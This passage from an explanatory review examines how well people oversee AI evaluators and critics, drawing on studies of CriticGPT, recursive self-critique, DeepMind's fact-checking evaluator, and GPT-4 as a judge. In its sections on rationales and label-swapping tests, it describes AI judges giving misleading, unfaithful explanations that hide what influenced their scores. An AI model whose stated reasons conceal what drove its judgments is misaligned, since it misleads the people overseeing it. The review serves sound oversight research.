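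CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When contractors re-rated flawless answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed a false critique.

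Neither critic was explaining a score, so its text could not be faithful or unfaithful to one. People benefited because many of the criticisms were true. But *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that the tasks in such studies were simple compared with problems that require deep expertise, where checking a criticism can be hard.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested people on exam questions that they answered less accurately than the AI did. In one experiment with maths questions, 46.1% of the AI's answers were correct. People who assessed those answers reached 53.1% accuracy, and people who assessed the AI's critiques of the answers reached 56.3%. This gain of about three points was much smaller than the one in the experiment with hidden flaws.

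### Reviewing a verdict along with its reasons

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied how people decide whether to accept an evaluator's verdict, a decision that people in the experiments with critics did not have to make. Their evaluator judges whether a sentence written by the language model Gemini is accurate by searching the web, selecting quotations and reasoning about each claim. It runs 50 times and takes the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of valid runs that agree.

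On 1,918 sentences, the evaluator was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the evaluator's confidence was 62% or less. It was right on only 60.5% of these, so reviewers had many wrong verdicts to catch. The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people, and each group saw different parts of the evaluator's output. The table gives the accuracy of five of these groups.

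| What people saw | When the evaluator was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the evaluator | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases, each with reasoning and verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

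People who saw the evaluator's reasoning and verdict caught fewer of its mistakes than people who saw none of its output, even though the researchers had warned them several times that the output could be misleading. Seeing only the quotations helped people when the evaluator was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Readers can also check the quotations, since each came word for word from a web page.

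The harm was significant only when people saw the verdict with either reasoning or a confidence level. People who saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without the verdict, also did worse when the verdict was wrong, but not significantly so. The effects could still be similar in size across these groups, so the results don't show that the reasoning alone caused the harm, and how much each part contributed remains uncertain.

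The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Of the nine kinds of help, only the quotations with search results significantly improved overall accuracy on these sentences. In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together now lowered overall accuracy.

When the evaluator was more confident, it was usually right, and people who followed it did well. But across all sentences, people with help were less accurate than the evaluator alone. Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the evaluator's confident verdicts and having people decide the rest with the quotations, which raised accuracy to 91.3%. People improved accuracy most where the evaluator was unsure, but its stated reasons did not help them there.

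### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Experiments on factual questions show a similar pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions after seeing an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. When a right answer came without sources, 78.2% of people agreed with it if it had an explanation and 67.2% if it did not. Explanations also increased agreement with wrong answers.

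The researchers produced these explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, so the explanations didn't report how the AI had reached its answer. Even so, a careful reader could have caught some of the wrong answers from the explanation alone, because 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. The other nine explanations for wrong answers contained no such contradiction, and neither did any of those for right answers.

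Even readers who check may be biased by what they have already read. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers written by GPT-4 and could research the claims online. Afterward, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, with 192 people, some saw arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Jain and colleagues' opposing cases didn't help even when the evaluator was wrong, though people may have skipped the long texts.

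An explanation can also make reviewers' scores more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the new ratings and hidden real disagreement, but the comparison covers only one paper.

One way to prevent anchoring is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that people who only approve an AI's proposals tend to accept them, especially under time pressure. It proposes that experts first write down what information an answer should contain, so that they decide what matters before they see any rationale from the AI. The AI would then only check whether the answer contains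 that information.

### How well people report their own reasons

Human graders' explanations of their scores can be unfaithful too. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what caused their judgments. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position.

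Critics accepted many of these findings but disputed how far they extend. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that people in many of the experiments had seen only one version of the situation, so they could not have noticed what difference a change would make. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while working on a task than when they reconstruct them later. Smith and Miller's point also applies to label-swapping tests, where an LLM judge receives one arrangement of labels at a time. This may explain why the judge's rationale does not mention the label, but the rationale still misleads readers.

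In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) examined how ten tutors explained their grades for essays by secondary school students. The 400 gradings included marks on ten criteria, written comments and passages highlighted as evidence. The researchers built a formula to reconstruct how well each grade was supported. Removing a criterion could lower the formula's result a lot, but removing highlighted passages had little effect. They suggest that tutors may have picked the passages after deciding on their marks, to justify them.

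The formula makes this result almost inevitable. For a criterion with n highlighted passages, the support is

support = (1/n) · Σ (marks given / maximum marks) = marks given / maximum marks,

because every passage contributes the same fraction. With four passages and 2 marks out of 3, the support is 0.67, and it is still 0.67 after the removal of three passages. Only removing the last one changes it, to zero. Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't reveal what caused the grades. To find that out, someone would have to change the essay and have tutors grade it again, ideally without remembering the first version.

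The AI in the peer-review study also read the four original critiques and inferred a rating from each. Its ratings averaged 7, while the reviewers' own averaged 5.75. The AI may have misread the critiques, or the reviewers may have been harsher in their scores than in their comments.

This suggests that complete faithfulness is too strict a standard for a model that replaces a human grader, since the grader would fail it too, but it doesn't make the model's rationale more reliable. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same items with the same swapped labels, and count how often each mentioned a label that had changed the score. There are still reasons to ask more of the model. One evaluator may score millions of items, so an undisclosed influence affects all of them, whereas different graders' quirks can partly cancel out. Developers can also rerun a model repeatedly on altered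 items, which gives them better evidence than the model's own explanation.

### What experts and models notice

A rationale can direct attention to the wrong things even if every statement in it is true. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of AI-written answers and explain their choices. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and then explained its choices. It agreed with the experts on 64% of the nutrition questions and 60% of the mental health questions, while the experts agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, or one question out of 25.

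The experts looked for errors and possible harm. One psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, and a dietitian rejected a misleading statement about carbohydrates. GPT-4 often missed such problems and praised answers for being detailed and following the instructions. The experts used "clear" for answers that were short and simple enough for a worried client, while GPT-4 often used it for thorough ones.

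A reader who checked GPT-4's praise might confirm that the answer was detailed and still not learn that it was dangerous. Checkable claims can help readers only with the problems that a rationale mentions. An expert might notice that the danger was left out, but a lay reader, who needs the help most, probably would not. GPT-4 was the only judge in the study, and newer models may recognise more of the dangers.

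### What each use requires

Whether an unfaithful rationale is good enough depends on what the reader wants to do with it:

| Use | What the rationale needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the item | Grounding, and enough detail to act on | Check the claims against the item |
| Catch wrong scores | Grounding, and coverage of the serious faults | Measure readers' accuracy on right and wrong scores separately |
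| Contest a score | Faithfulness about the reasons that decided it | Remove the stated fault and have the item scored again |
| Audit the evaluator for bias | Faithfulness, including disclosure of improper influences | Change the suspected influence and compare scores and rationales |

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) gives a more detailed standard for critiques used to correct an item. People write critiques of a video caption, and a model uses them to revise the caption. A critique has to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix it. None of these requirements concerns why the critic gave a particular score, and the repair test for photographs also worked without that information.

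Catching a wrong score is harder, because a false reason doesn't prove that the score is wrong. Con-J chose the right answer about the soldiers, but its rationale described the wrong answer as accurate. A reviewer who rejected the verdict because of that mistake would have overturned a correct verdict. Reviewers can use the rationale to decide where to look, but they then have to judge the item themselves.

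People who contest a score need to know what it was based on. Suppose an evaluator gives a news summary 2 out of 5, citing only a wrong year, and the writer proves that the year is right. If the explanation was faithful, a new evaluation that takes the proof into account should raise the score. If the score stays at 2, the writer still doesn't know what to challenge next.
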